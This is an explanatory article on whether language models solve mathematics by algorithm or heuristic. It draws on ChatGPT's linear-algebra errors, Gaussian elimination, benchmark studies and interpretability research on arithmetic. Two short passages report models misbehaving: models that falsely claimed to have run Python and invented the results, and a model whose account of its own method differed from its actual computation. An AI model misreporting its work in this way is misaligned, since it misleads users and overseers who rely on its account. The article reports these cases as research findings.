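# Heuristic and systematic problem solving in language models

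## Gaussian elimination and how a chatbot produces a solution

Language models write text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in late 2022, is the best-known example. When a user gives it a mathematics problem, it usually returns what looks like a student's worked answer, with a method, some steps and a result. The model may have used an *algorithm*, a finite, fully specified procedure that gives the right result on every input in its stated range. Or it may have used *heuristics*, rules that often give the right result, or narrow the possibilities, without a guarantee. Both can lead to the same answer and even the same printed steps, so telling them apart takes some care. Linear algebra, the mathematics of linear equations, is a convenient place to try because a reader can check every step.

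Three teachers at the Jerusalem College of Technology ran into the problem early. In June 2023 Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches (2023), in *ChatGPT may excel in States Medical Licensing Examination*, reported what happened when they put questions from a first course in linear algebra to ChatGPT. Some answers were accurate and well argued, including a correct proof of a standard theorem. Others contained plain errors of algebra and logic. Their main test was this system:

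```
 x −  y + z = 0
2x + 2y − z = 0
 x −  y − z = 0
```

The system's only solution is x = y = z = 0. ChatGPT added the top and bottom equations and got x = y. It substituted this into the middle equation to get z = 4x, then substituted that into the top equation to get y = 5x. These steps are correct, but ChatGPT then listed only y = 5x and z = 4x, left x free, and concluded that the system has infinitely many solutions. It had dropped x = y, which together with y = 5x forces x to be zero. Substitution would have exposed the mistake, since x = 1 gives the triple (1, 5, 4), which makes the left side of the middle equation 8 instead of 0.

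When asked again and told to use Gauss's elimination method, ChatGPT agreed but went back to ad hoc substitution, this time reaching the correct solution. When asked how one system could have two different solution sets, it replied that elimination works only for certain systems, which is false. The newer version 4.0 began by treating two different equations as identical. As the question was repeated in the same session, it gave correct answers in different styles and then made a similar error.

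ChatGPT's results on other tests were just as uneven. It handled one question about the span of three vectors (all the vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them) very well. But it gave a false proof that (1, 2, 3) lies in the span of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Both of those vectors have a zero in the third place, so no combination of them can have a 3 there. On a question about linear independence, it reached the right conclusion through incorrect algebra.

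Bagno and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT lacked logical inference, and they suggested that it "appears to be attempting to solve the system heuristically", whereas older mathematical software runs deterministic algorithms. They examined only a handful of conversations and did not count how often each error occurred. They also saw only the transcripts, so "heuristically" is a guess about the process behind them, though it seems a reasonable one. A careful student who keeps track of every equation can solve the system by substitution, but the transcript shows no bookkeeping to ensure that each equation gets used.

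These failures are in the past. Bagno, Dana-Picard and Reches (2024) found in *ChatGPT in Linear Algebra* that within three months ChatGPT could solve a system of this size quickly and flawlessly, and by late 2026 the strongest models were proving research theorems that had been open for decades. The question about method that these failures first raised still remains.

### The elimination procedure

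Gaussian elimination removes one unknown at a time until the last equation contains only one. The method is much older than Gauss: Dolean and Tabeart (2026), in *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications*, trace it to a Chinese text of about 200 AD, *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*. Take the system

```
(A)   x +  y +  z =  6
(B)  2x + 3y +  z = 11
(C)   x −  y + 2z =  5
```

Equation A will serve to remove x from the other two. B contains 2x, so subtract twice A from B: the left side becomes y − z and the right side 11 − 12. C contains x once, so subtract A from C once. This leaves

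```
(A)   x +  y +  z =  6
(B′)       y −  z = −1
(C′)     −2y +  z = −1
```

Now B′ removes y from C′. Since C′ contains −2y, add twice B′ to it:

```
(C″)           −z = −3
```

So z = 3. Putting this into B′ gives y = 2, and putting both into A gives x = 1. The solution is (1, 2, 3), and it satisfies all three of the original equations.

Gaussian elimination is an algorithm because the current numbers determine each step, with no need for insight, and because the finite number of rows and columns guarantees that it stops. *Basic linear algebra methods for quantum problems* (2026) gives the rule for stage k, which uses the coefficient in row k and column k, called the pivot. For each lower row, the solver divides the row's entry in column k by the pivot, multiplies row k by the result, and subtracts the product from the lower row. If the pivot is zero, the solver swaps row k with a lower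 row whose entry in that column is not zero, or moves on to the next column if there is none.

Each step also preserves the set of solutions. Any triple that satisfies A and B also satisfies B′, which is B minus twice A. Adding twice A to B′ gives B again, so any triple that satisfies A and B′ also satisfies B. The new system therefore has exactly the same solutions as the old one, and this remains true after any number of steps. ChatGPT's 2023 answer lacked this bookkeeping. On the Jerusalem system, elimination needs two subtractions, which leave 4y − 3z = 0 and −2z = 0. Then z, y and x are all zero, and no equation has been dropped.

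Elimination also shows when a system has no solution or many. Suppose C were 3x + 4y + 2z = 17, the sum of A and B. Subtracting three times A leaves y − z = −1, which is the same as B′, and subtracting B′ leaves 0 = 0. C therefore adds no information, and z may take any value, with y = z − 1 and x = 7 − 2z. If the right side of C were 18, the last line would be 0 = 1, and the system would have no solution.

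A solver gets these guarantees only if it follows the conditions in the rule. Bagno and colleagues gave ChatGPT a system containing an unspecified number a and asked for which values of a it has one solution or none. ChatGPT's first subtractions were correct. It then cleared an entry by multiplying a row by (−a − 1)/(1 − a), which is valid unless a = 1, because the divisor is then zero. When a = 1, the row reads 0 = −1, so the system has no solution. ChatGPT used the operations of elimination but didn't test for a zero pivot, so it missed this case and wrongly stated that no value of a leaves the system without a solution.

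(The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, and division by a tiny pivot magnifies rounding errors, so practical programs swap rows to keep the pivots large.)

### How a language model writes a solution

The software first splits the user's question into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, digits or symbols. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the lists using *weights*, which are numbers adjusted during training. Nearly all current models are *transformers*, which use an "attention" mechanism to draw on the most relevant parts of the input (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. One run from input to next token is called a *single pass*. It uses a fixed number of layers and produces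 no intermediate text.

The software then picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A full solution to the system above takes hundreds of passes. This randomness is probably a large part of why ChatGPT 4.0 could solve a system, solve it again in another style, and then get it wrong, because correct and incorrect continuations both had a fair probability. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, including any mistakes in them. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), an evaluation of the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, found that after an algebraic mistake the program mostly carried the wrong value consistently through the rest of the computation.

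In *pre-training*, developers show the model an enormous quantity of text and adjust its weights to improve its predictions, but no one programs elimination into it. The text presumably includes textbooks and worked exercises, and the model has to learn something about linear equations to predict them well. It may learn the procedure itself, a collection of shortcuts, or some mixture, and the training objective favours one of these only to the extent that it improves the predictions.

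A model can answer at once or first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call *written reasoning* or a chain of thought. These steps can make a large difference because the model can use a written result in every later pass. *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 1,000 algebra word problems. ChatGPT failed on 84% of them when it gave answers without working and on 20% when it showed its work.

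Developers give *reasoning models* further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For mathematics, the reward commonly depends on an answer that a computer can verify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of the recent gains in capability have come from such training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models. In July 2025, reasoning models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They now have little difficulty with small linear algebra problems, such as finding the determinant of a 3 by 3 matrix. The determinant is a number that is zero exactly when elimination fails to find a unique solution. In *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal,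 Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026), nine of ten models had perfect or near-perfect scores on this task without using any tools.

### Describing a procedure and running it

When a model writes that it will use Gaussian elimination, the sentence only adds to the text. It makes row operations more likely to follow, because they follow such sentences in textbooks, and in a good model this influence may be strong enough to produce a perfect elimination. An ordinary program would call a routine that computes each multiplier and updates each row. The model's sentence starts no such routine, and no part of the system checks that the next line is B minus twice A.

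The model could produce the −1 in the line y − z = −1 by computing 11 − 12 in its layers. It could also draw on a very similar exercise from its training, or estimate the final answer internally and fit the line to it. The printed line is the same in all three cases. Training doesn't determine which method the model uses either, because pre-training favours likely text and a reward for the final answer favours any method that tends to reach the correct answer.

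There is direct evidence that a language model's description of its method can differ from the process it uses. In a mild example from 2023, visible in the transcript, ChatGPT said it would use Gauss's method and then used substitution. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on the internal activity of one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. Researchers found parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit, but the model's own explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

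A language model can run the procedure it names. If it writes out every line of an elimination correctly, the written solution is an execution of the algorithm, and a reader can verify it without knowing anything about the model's layers. If lines are missing or wrong, the text doesn't show a complete and correct execution. Nor does one correct solution prove that the model will solve the next system of equations the same way.

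### Handing the procedure to a tool

A model can also hand the work to a program that runs the algorithm. With a *code interpreter*, the model writes a short program, separate software executes it, and the output is added to the text that the model reads on its next pass. A few lines of Python using the numerical library NumPy would solve the system above. Dolean and Tabeart note that the default solver in such libraries is a form of Gaussian elimination, so the program would carry out the procedure, including the row swaps.

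The model still has to set up the right equations. *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (2026) compared two arrangements on 100 engineering problems whose equations need numerical approximation. When six models predicted the answers directly, their average relative errors ranged from 76.5% to 126.2%. When the models only formulated the equations and a classical solver did the iteration, the errors fell to between 22.5% and 30.1%, which is much better but still poor for engineering. A solver works on whatever equation it receives, so faulty formulations probably cause much of the remaining error.

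The model also has to actually call the tool. Agarwal and colleagues disabled all tools in their tests, and models that gave up on the hardest matrix problems often wrote as if they had run Python or NumPy and made up the results. A model can write that it ran code as easily as it can write any other sentence, so users can check whether the code ran by looking for the software's log of the call.

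The model also has to use the tool's result properly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. Across twelve models, they measured separately whether a model could judge a supplied answer and whether it would adopt that answer when solving the problem. On one family of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them. A working elimination routine will rarely return a wrong value for a small system, but if the model miscopies a coefficient, the routine will return the right solution to the wrong equations. These results give little reason to expect that the model will then reject that solution.

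## Four separate questions about a solution: correctness, justification, generality and cost

When a tool returns the right solution to the wrong equations, the software has worked correctly and the user still has a wrong answer. So asking whether a solution is "right" is too vague. It helps to ask about four properties, each of which belongs to a different thing:

- *Correctness* is a property of the answer. An answer is correct if it is true and covers everything that the question asked for.
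- *Justification* is a property of the written solution. A solution justifies its answer if each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps, and if the steps together establish the whole answer instead of a part of it.
- *Generality* is a property of the method, relative to a stated range of inputs. A method is general over a range if, carried out without slips, it gives the right result on every input in that range.
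- *Cost* is the amount of work the method takes, counted in arithmetic operations, tokens or time. It usually depends on the size of the problem.

A justified answer must be correct if its premises are true. Otherwise, having one of the four properties rarely guarantees another. For example, a general method can still give a wrong answer if the solver makes a mistake. In the elimination in the first section, writing 11 − 12 = 1 instead of −1 leads to (7, 0, −1), which satisfies equations A and C but makes the left side of B equal to 13 instead of 11.

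### Small cases that separate them

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. The answer is correct, since 16 goes into 64 four times, but the step is invalid. Only a factor shared by the top and bottom can be cancelled, and these sixes are digits, one standing for 6 and the other for 60. Striking out the threes in 13/39 in the same way gives 1/9, but the correct value is 1/3.

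The student's method of striking out the shared digit rarely works. If the top number has the digits a and b, and the bottom number has the digits b and c, striking out the b's gives a/c. This is right only if (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c, which simplifies to 9ac = b(10a − c). For 16/64, both sides are 36, but for 13/39 the left side is 81 and the right side is 3. With digits from 1 to 9, there are 360 fractions below one that have this form, and the method works on four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The student would get full marks on a test made up of those four questions if it were graded on final answers.

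Guessing is easier to defend for the system in the first section, x + y + z = 6, 2x + 3y + z = 11 and x − y + 2z = 5. Someone who hopes for positive whole numbers has only ten triples to try, because the numbers must add up to 6. In the natural order, the first is (1, 1, 4), which fails the second equation, and the next is (1, 2, 3), which satisfies all three. This takes less work than elimination. Substitution also proves that (1, 2, 3) is a solution, however the solver found it.

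Substituting a solution back into the equations doesn't prove that it is the only one. If the third equation is replaced by x + 2y = 5, the guess (1, 2, 3) still passes every test, but so does (3, 1, 2). Elimination would show this, because the second and third equations both reduce to y − z = −1. As with the redundant equation in the first section, z can take any value. The answer (1, 2, 3) is then correct if the task was to find a solution but incomplete if the task was to solve the system, and a grader who only substitutes the numbers back in will not notice that it is incomplete.

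Guessing whole numbers isn't general either. If the 2z in the third equation of the original system is changed to z, the only solution is (4, 1/2, 3/2), which a search through whole numbers can't find.

*Cofactor expansion*, a textbook way to compute determinants, has the opposite profile. It breaks a determinant into smaller ones with alternating signs. For the coefficients of the original system it gives

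```
1·(3·2 − 1·(−1)) − 1·(2·2 − 1·1) + 1·(2·(−1) − 3·1) = 7 − 3 − 5 = −1
```

Every step is valid and the method works for every square matrix, but the number of operations grows like n factorial, which makes it impractical for large ones. Elimination also gives a determinant of −1, the product of the three pivots 1, 1 and −1.

The determinant of the original system is −1. Because it is not zero, the system has exactly one solution. Substitution and the determinant together therefore fully justify (1, 2, 3) as the answer, even though the solver found it by trying numbers. The same argument does not apply to the version with x + 2y = 5, where the determinant is 0 and the system does not have exactly one solution.

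### Hard cases for the line between heuristic and algorithm

Some methods are hard to classify as algorithms or heuristics, although an algorithm's guarantee of a correct result on every input seems to distinguish the two clearly.

Suppose someone reports that multiplying the matrices P and Q gives R. A randomized test due to the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds can check this without redoing the multiplication. The test picks a random list v of zeros and ones and compares P(Qv) with Rv. These always agree if the report is true, and differ at least half the time if it is false. They differ that often because PQ − R then has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Whatever the other entries of v are, at most one of the two choices for its j-th entry can make the i-th entry of (PQ − R)v zero. After twenty independent rounds, the chance of missing the error is below one in a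 million.

Strictly, this test doesn't meet the definition, because it can err. Computer scientists still call it a randomized algorithm, which seems reasonable because its error bound holds for each input separately, and more rounds can make the probability of error as small as desired. A heuristic's success rate, by contrast, is an average over a collection of inputs. A method that scores 97% on 100 questions might always get the same three wrong, and repeating it wouldn't help with those. Language models also choose tokens partly at random, but this doesn't make them randomized algorithms, because no one has proved an error bound for them that holds for each question.

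A lookup table of all 100 sums of two digits counts as an algorithm because it is finite, fully specified and right on every input in its range, even though reading off an entry involves no adding. So memorisation alone doesn't make a method heuristic. But a table for pairs of ten-digit numbers would need nearly 10²⁰ entries, so a system that relies on stored sums has to handle most of those pairs some other way. If it answers with whichever stored sum looks closest, it is using a heuristic.

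Some shortcuts are justified by a theorem. For example, if two rows of a matrix are equal, its determinant is zero. Swapping two rows reverses the sign of a determinant, but swapping equal rows leaves the matrix unchanged, so the determinant equals its own negative and must be zero. For matrices with two equal rows, this shortcut is an algorithm, and it takes far less computation than elimination. It becomes a heuristic when a solver stops checking that the rows are equal, for instance by applying it to rows that look alike at a glance, such as (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake in the Jerusalem test when it divided by 1 − a without checking whether a = 1.

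When a solver guesses and then fully checks each guess, any answer that passes is right, but the solver may never find one. The whole-number search, for example, never finds the solution (4, 1/2, 3/2). Guessing and checking becomes an algorithm, though often a slow one, if the guesses run through a finite list that must contain the answer. To find a factor of 91, one can try 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stop at 7. A hunch about which candidates to try first can save a lot of time without weakening the guarantee, as long as the solver is prepared to go through the rest of the list. Many practical algorithms use heuristics in this way.

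So whether a method is a heuristic depends on what it guarantees and for which inputs, not on whether it looks like insight, memory or luck.

### Does the route matter if the result is justified?

In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but other chemists will still judge it by the experiments. The mathematician George Pólya made a related point in *How to Solve It* (1945), a handbook for students and teachers. He recommended guessing, drawing a figure, working backwards and solving an easier version of the problem first. Pólya considered such heuristic reasoning provisional, like the scaffolding used to put up a building, and harmful only when someone presents it as a proof.

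On this view, nothing is wrong with the guess (1, 2, 3), since it is backed by substitution and a non-zero determinant. Similarly, if a language model finds a proof by some untidy process and the proof passes a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only when every step follows by stated rules, the theorem holds. This view seems clearly right, though incomplete, and it is why the research theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 don't depend on anyone understanding how those systems search.

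Checking an answer shows only that this one answer is correct, but someone who relies on a solver usually wants to use it again, often without checking. Suppose a solver has returned solutions to ten systems of equations, and the user has confirmed each one by substituting it back into the equations. The ten answers would look the same whether the solver was reliably using elimination or was trying small whole numbers that happened to work every time. The eleventh answer deserves trust if the solver was using elimination, but it may be badly wrong if the solver was trying small whole numbers.

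Much of this disagreement depends on whether a full and quick check is available. For a proposed solution to a linear system, substitution provides much of that check in a few lines. A determinant is harder to check because a bare value of −1 gives the reader nothing to substitute, and the obvious check is to compute the determinant again. Pólya's attitude works well for both people and machines when checking is easy. Otherwise, a reader has to rely on the written steps or the solver's record.

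A long record of correct answers to varied questions is a reason to expect correct answers to similar ones, even if nobody has examined the method that produced them. But it is hard to know how similar the new questions must be, because that depends on how general the method is.

People also mix methods. In studies of children's addition in the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Siegler found that the same child would recall one sum from memory, count up from the larger number for another, and split a third into easier parts. Averaging response times over all the sums had made it look as if children always counted up. An adult who adds 48 and 39 may compute 48 + 40 − 1, which is a sound shortcut, or may just say "nearly 90", which is an estimate. Mixing strategies is therefore not a sign of defective reasoning. But an adult who has learned column addition can usually return to it when the numbers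 are long or a mistake would be serious. We have to test whether a language model has a general procedure to return to, and average accuracy can hide a mixture of methods just as average response times did.

### Testing generality from outside

A tester who cannot see the method can still vary the question. In a linear system, the tester can rename the unknowns, reorder the equations or double both sides of one of them. These changes leave the solution the same except for the names, so a general method should work equally well on every version. The tester can also choose changes that distinguish between methods. Replacing the third equation with x + 2y = 5 makes no difference to someone who stops at the first triple that fits, but it changes the outcome of elimination.

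One real failure on such a test shows that the method, as the solver carries it out, does not cover the whole range, but no number of successes can show that it does unless the range is small enough to test completely. Failures also need interpreting, because a solver with a general method may make more mistakes as the numbers get longer.

The best-known test of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) started from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems that need only the four arithmetic operations. The GSM8K questions had been public for years, so models might have seen some of them in training. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, and they added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to come out whole. They generated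 50 versions of each template, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them with eight worked examples.

Scores varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for one small model, Gemma2-9B, and around 15 for another, Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was above the middle of the scores on the new versions. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test questions had leaked into the training data, and hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training instead of reasoning logically.

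The spread between sets is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically lie about 18 points apart. The models' fallibility is therefore enough to explain gaps of 12 and 15 points. The software always took the most probable next token, so these failures did not come from random sampling. A model that solved a template with some numbers and failed it with others did not have a reliable procedure for that template. The scores don't show whether it chose the wrong steps or only made arithmetic mistakes.

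The drop from the original questions to the new versions also has several possible causes. All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would show a drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to the original ones to keep the arithmetic comparable. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of their work, was designed to separate the possible causes. It tests whether each model's drop is statistically significant, tries four other prompt formats, two of which use code, and separately estimates the effect of larger numbers. Only a drop that remains after allowing for chance, prompt format and number size would be good evidence about the models' methods.

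The researchers also made questions longer. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, which comes to $31. A harder version cuts the rate again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, making the answer $24. The hardest also takes 25% off bills over $10, making it $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and by more each time. But longer problems give any solver more chances to make a mistake, so these drops are weaker evidence about a model's method than drops caused by changes that leave the required steps the same.

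The most striking test added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't, without changing the steps needed to solve the problem. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and the open model Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the scores of all the models tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the remark hardly improved accuracy in several of them, though some weaker models did much better with these examples.

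Two different models made the same unnecessary subtraction, removing the five small kiwis even though small kiwis count toward the total. A learned association between phrases of this kind and subtraction explains this better than random slips or harder arithmetic, which would not lead both models to the same error. The error is somewhat understandable, since school problems rarely mention a number for no reason, and a pupil might also wonder what the small kiwis are for. The shared error is good evidence that those models used a heuristic on those questions, but it falls well short of showing that they had no general procedures, and the models are long out of date.

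### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google in November, is a newer test for current models built on the same idea. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) look for questions that people find easy and that strong models sometimes get wrong. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

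Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family starts with a *seed* question that tests a single skill. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to get the seed wrong at least once in four attempts. The seed also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and absurd for a strong model to fail. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the other three prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, and models had to answer without web search or code.

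Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly. When they were allowed four attempts and needed only one success, they solved every family. A stricter measure tests consistency. Faisal explains that a family counts under this measure only if all 16 answers are right, from four attempts at each of four prompts. The five best averaged 85.8% on it, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved was between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points higher under the lenient rule than under the strict one.

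If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models' average of 85.8% is much higher, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. They answer most families correctly every time and a minority correctly only on some attempts. This description is more useful than a single accuracy figure to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. It is also what one would expect if the models' methods work well on most kinds of question in the exam and badly on a few.

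The seeds were selected because a model had answered them incorrectly, so the scores don't estimate how often these models fail on everyday questions in general. People also get some of these "easy" questions wrong. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though at least three of four raters answered each seed in the final set correctly. That average is below the best models' single-try scores. It can't be compared with the 85.8%, which requires 16 correct answers instead of one.

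The exam shows fairly little about symbolic reasoning because errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudge a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscount objects. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include a picture. A model that mistakes a green letter for a blue one may follow the instruction about third letters perfectly and still give a wrong list.

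Only 11 of the 136 families are the kind closest to algebra. Eight test manipulating symbols by strict rules, and three test basic arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. This fits the idea that written steps help a model apply a rule but do much less to correct its misreading of a picture.

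## Heuristics inside the network: how models add numbers

In the tests described so far, researchers change the question and observe how the answer changes. Anyone who has a model's weights can also examine the calculation itself, by recording or altering any number the network produces during a pass. Addition is a good place to start because most readers know the school algorithm, and a model can do small sums in a single pass, without written reasoning that would complicate the analysis.

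Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's position to another, and a part made up of thousands of simple units called *neurons*. A neuron computes one number, its *activation*, from the list of numbers at its position. It then adds a fixed pattern to that list, scaled by the activation, and this pattern can raise or lower the scores of particular output tokens. Researchers mainly use four techniques to find out what such parts do:

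- *Probing* trains a simple classifier to read some quantity, such as the sum, from the network's internal numbers.
- *Ablation* switches off part of the network and measures which answers then go wrong.
- *Activation patching* copies part of the internal activity from one prompt's run into another's, to see whether the answer changes accordingly.
- An *attribution graph* maps which internal features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to one particular answer.

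A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Ablation and patching change the computation, so they give better evidence of what causes the answer.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed case that language models do arithmetic with heuristics. They examined four open models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the entire answer in one pass rather than column by column.

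Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to get the problems right when the researchers replaced the activity of the others with its average. Around 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to that operation.

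The researchers then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to different pairs of numbers. Many of the plots showed regular shapes that correspond to simple rules:

- A *range* heuristic is active when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- A *modulo* heuristic is active when a number leaves a certain remainder, for instance when it is even.
- A *pattern* heuristic is active when the digits fit a template, such as any three-digit number with a 5 in the middle.

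For each operation, an automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such rule. The matching was fairly lenient, because a neuron counted as implementing a rule if the problems that most strongly activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers.

Many rules of this kind can together give the answer, though no single one does. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that interval. The table applies this rule and three others, invented for illustration, to 226 − 68. All the points are also invented.

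| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 159 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 (2 points) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result from 140 to 165 (2 points) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Result is even (1 point) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 (2 points) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The correct answer, 158, has the highest total, although no rule identifies it on its own. A language model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so each extra point multiplies a candidate's weight by about 2.7. If these four rules score every number from 0 to 999, 158 gets only about 16% of the probability. If three neurons implement each rule instead of one, every score triples and 158 gets about 97%, so a large number of weak contributions can produce a confident answer.

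Nikankin and colleagues tested the idea by ablation. They switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type and gave the model problems it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on the others. In the table, removing the last-digit rule leaves 158 tied with seven other even numbers from 150 to 164. A real model has more rules than the table, which probably explains why so many of its answers were still correct.

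In a second test, the researchers took each problem separately and removed neurons whose rules applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same was true of every saved version they tested from earlier in Pythia's training, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced some other method.

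The model's mistakes don't appear to come from a shortage of applicable rules. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Some stayed inactive when their rule applied or raised the correct number's score too little.

The ablations are good evidence that these neurons produce the answers. The evidence that the rules describe what the neurons do is weaker, because the researchers chose the categories by looking at the plots. They acknowledge that people tend to find the patterns they can recognise. They also note models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

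### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first section mentioned that one of Anthropic's models adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give the details. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Since a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for the neurons with 30 million *features*, which are usually easier to interpret. They then drew an attribution graph for the prompt. In simplified form, the calculation runs as follows:

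1. Some features register the rough size of the numbers, for example that one of them is near 57. Others register that 36 ends in 6 and that 59 ends in 9.
2. On the rough path, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
3. On the exact path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
4. The two results together favour 95.

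The last step works because consecutive numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. The nearby numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. In the school method, the 1 carried from 6 + 9 = 15 turns 80 into 90. The rough sum in the graph already includes that extra ten, so the model doesn't need a separate step for the carry.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Such entries are useful because a single unit cannot detect that a sum ends in 5 if it only adds a contribution from each last digit and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. If such a unit is active for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, it must also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, because the second two sums use the same four contributions as the first two. The network therefore first needs separate units for particular pairs, which it can then combine.

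Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year of publication. The journal began around 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 features with features for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is consistent with the features supplying the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

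The model can also use a sum without outputting it. The features for 4 + 5 normally favour the answer 9. In the Python expression (4 + 5) * 3, other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate value to compute 27. The model thus reuses the same addition features in several larger calculations, as a program reuses a subroutine.

As the first section noted, when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They drew another graph for the answer in that conversation and found the same addition features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9, but the graph shows a rough sum instead of a carry. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to training, in which a model learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training text but learns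 to calculate through a separate process.

The researchers present this single example as one of their successes. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features reproduce the model's activity imperfectly, so the model may perform steps that are missing from the graph. The absence of a carry is therefore less certain than the presence of the two paths, for which the changed year is direct evidence. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

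### Small networks that learn a compact algorithm

Some networks add in a much tidier way. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, the transformer had one layer and the modulus was 113.

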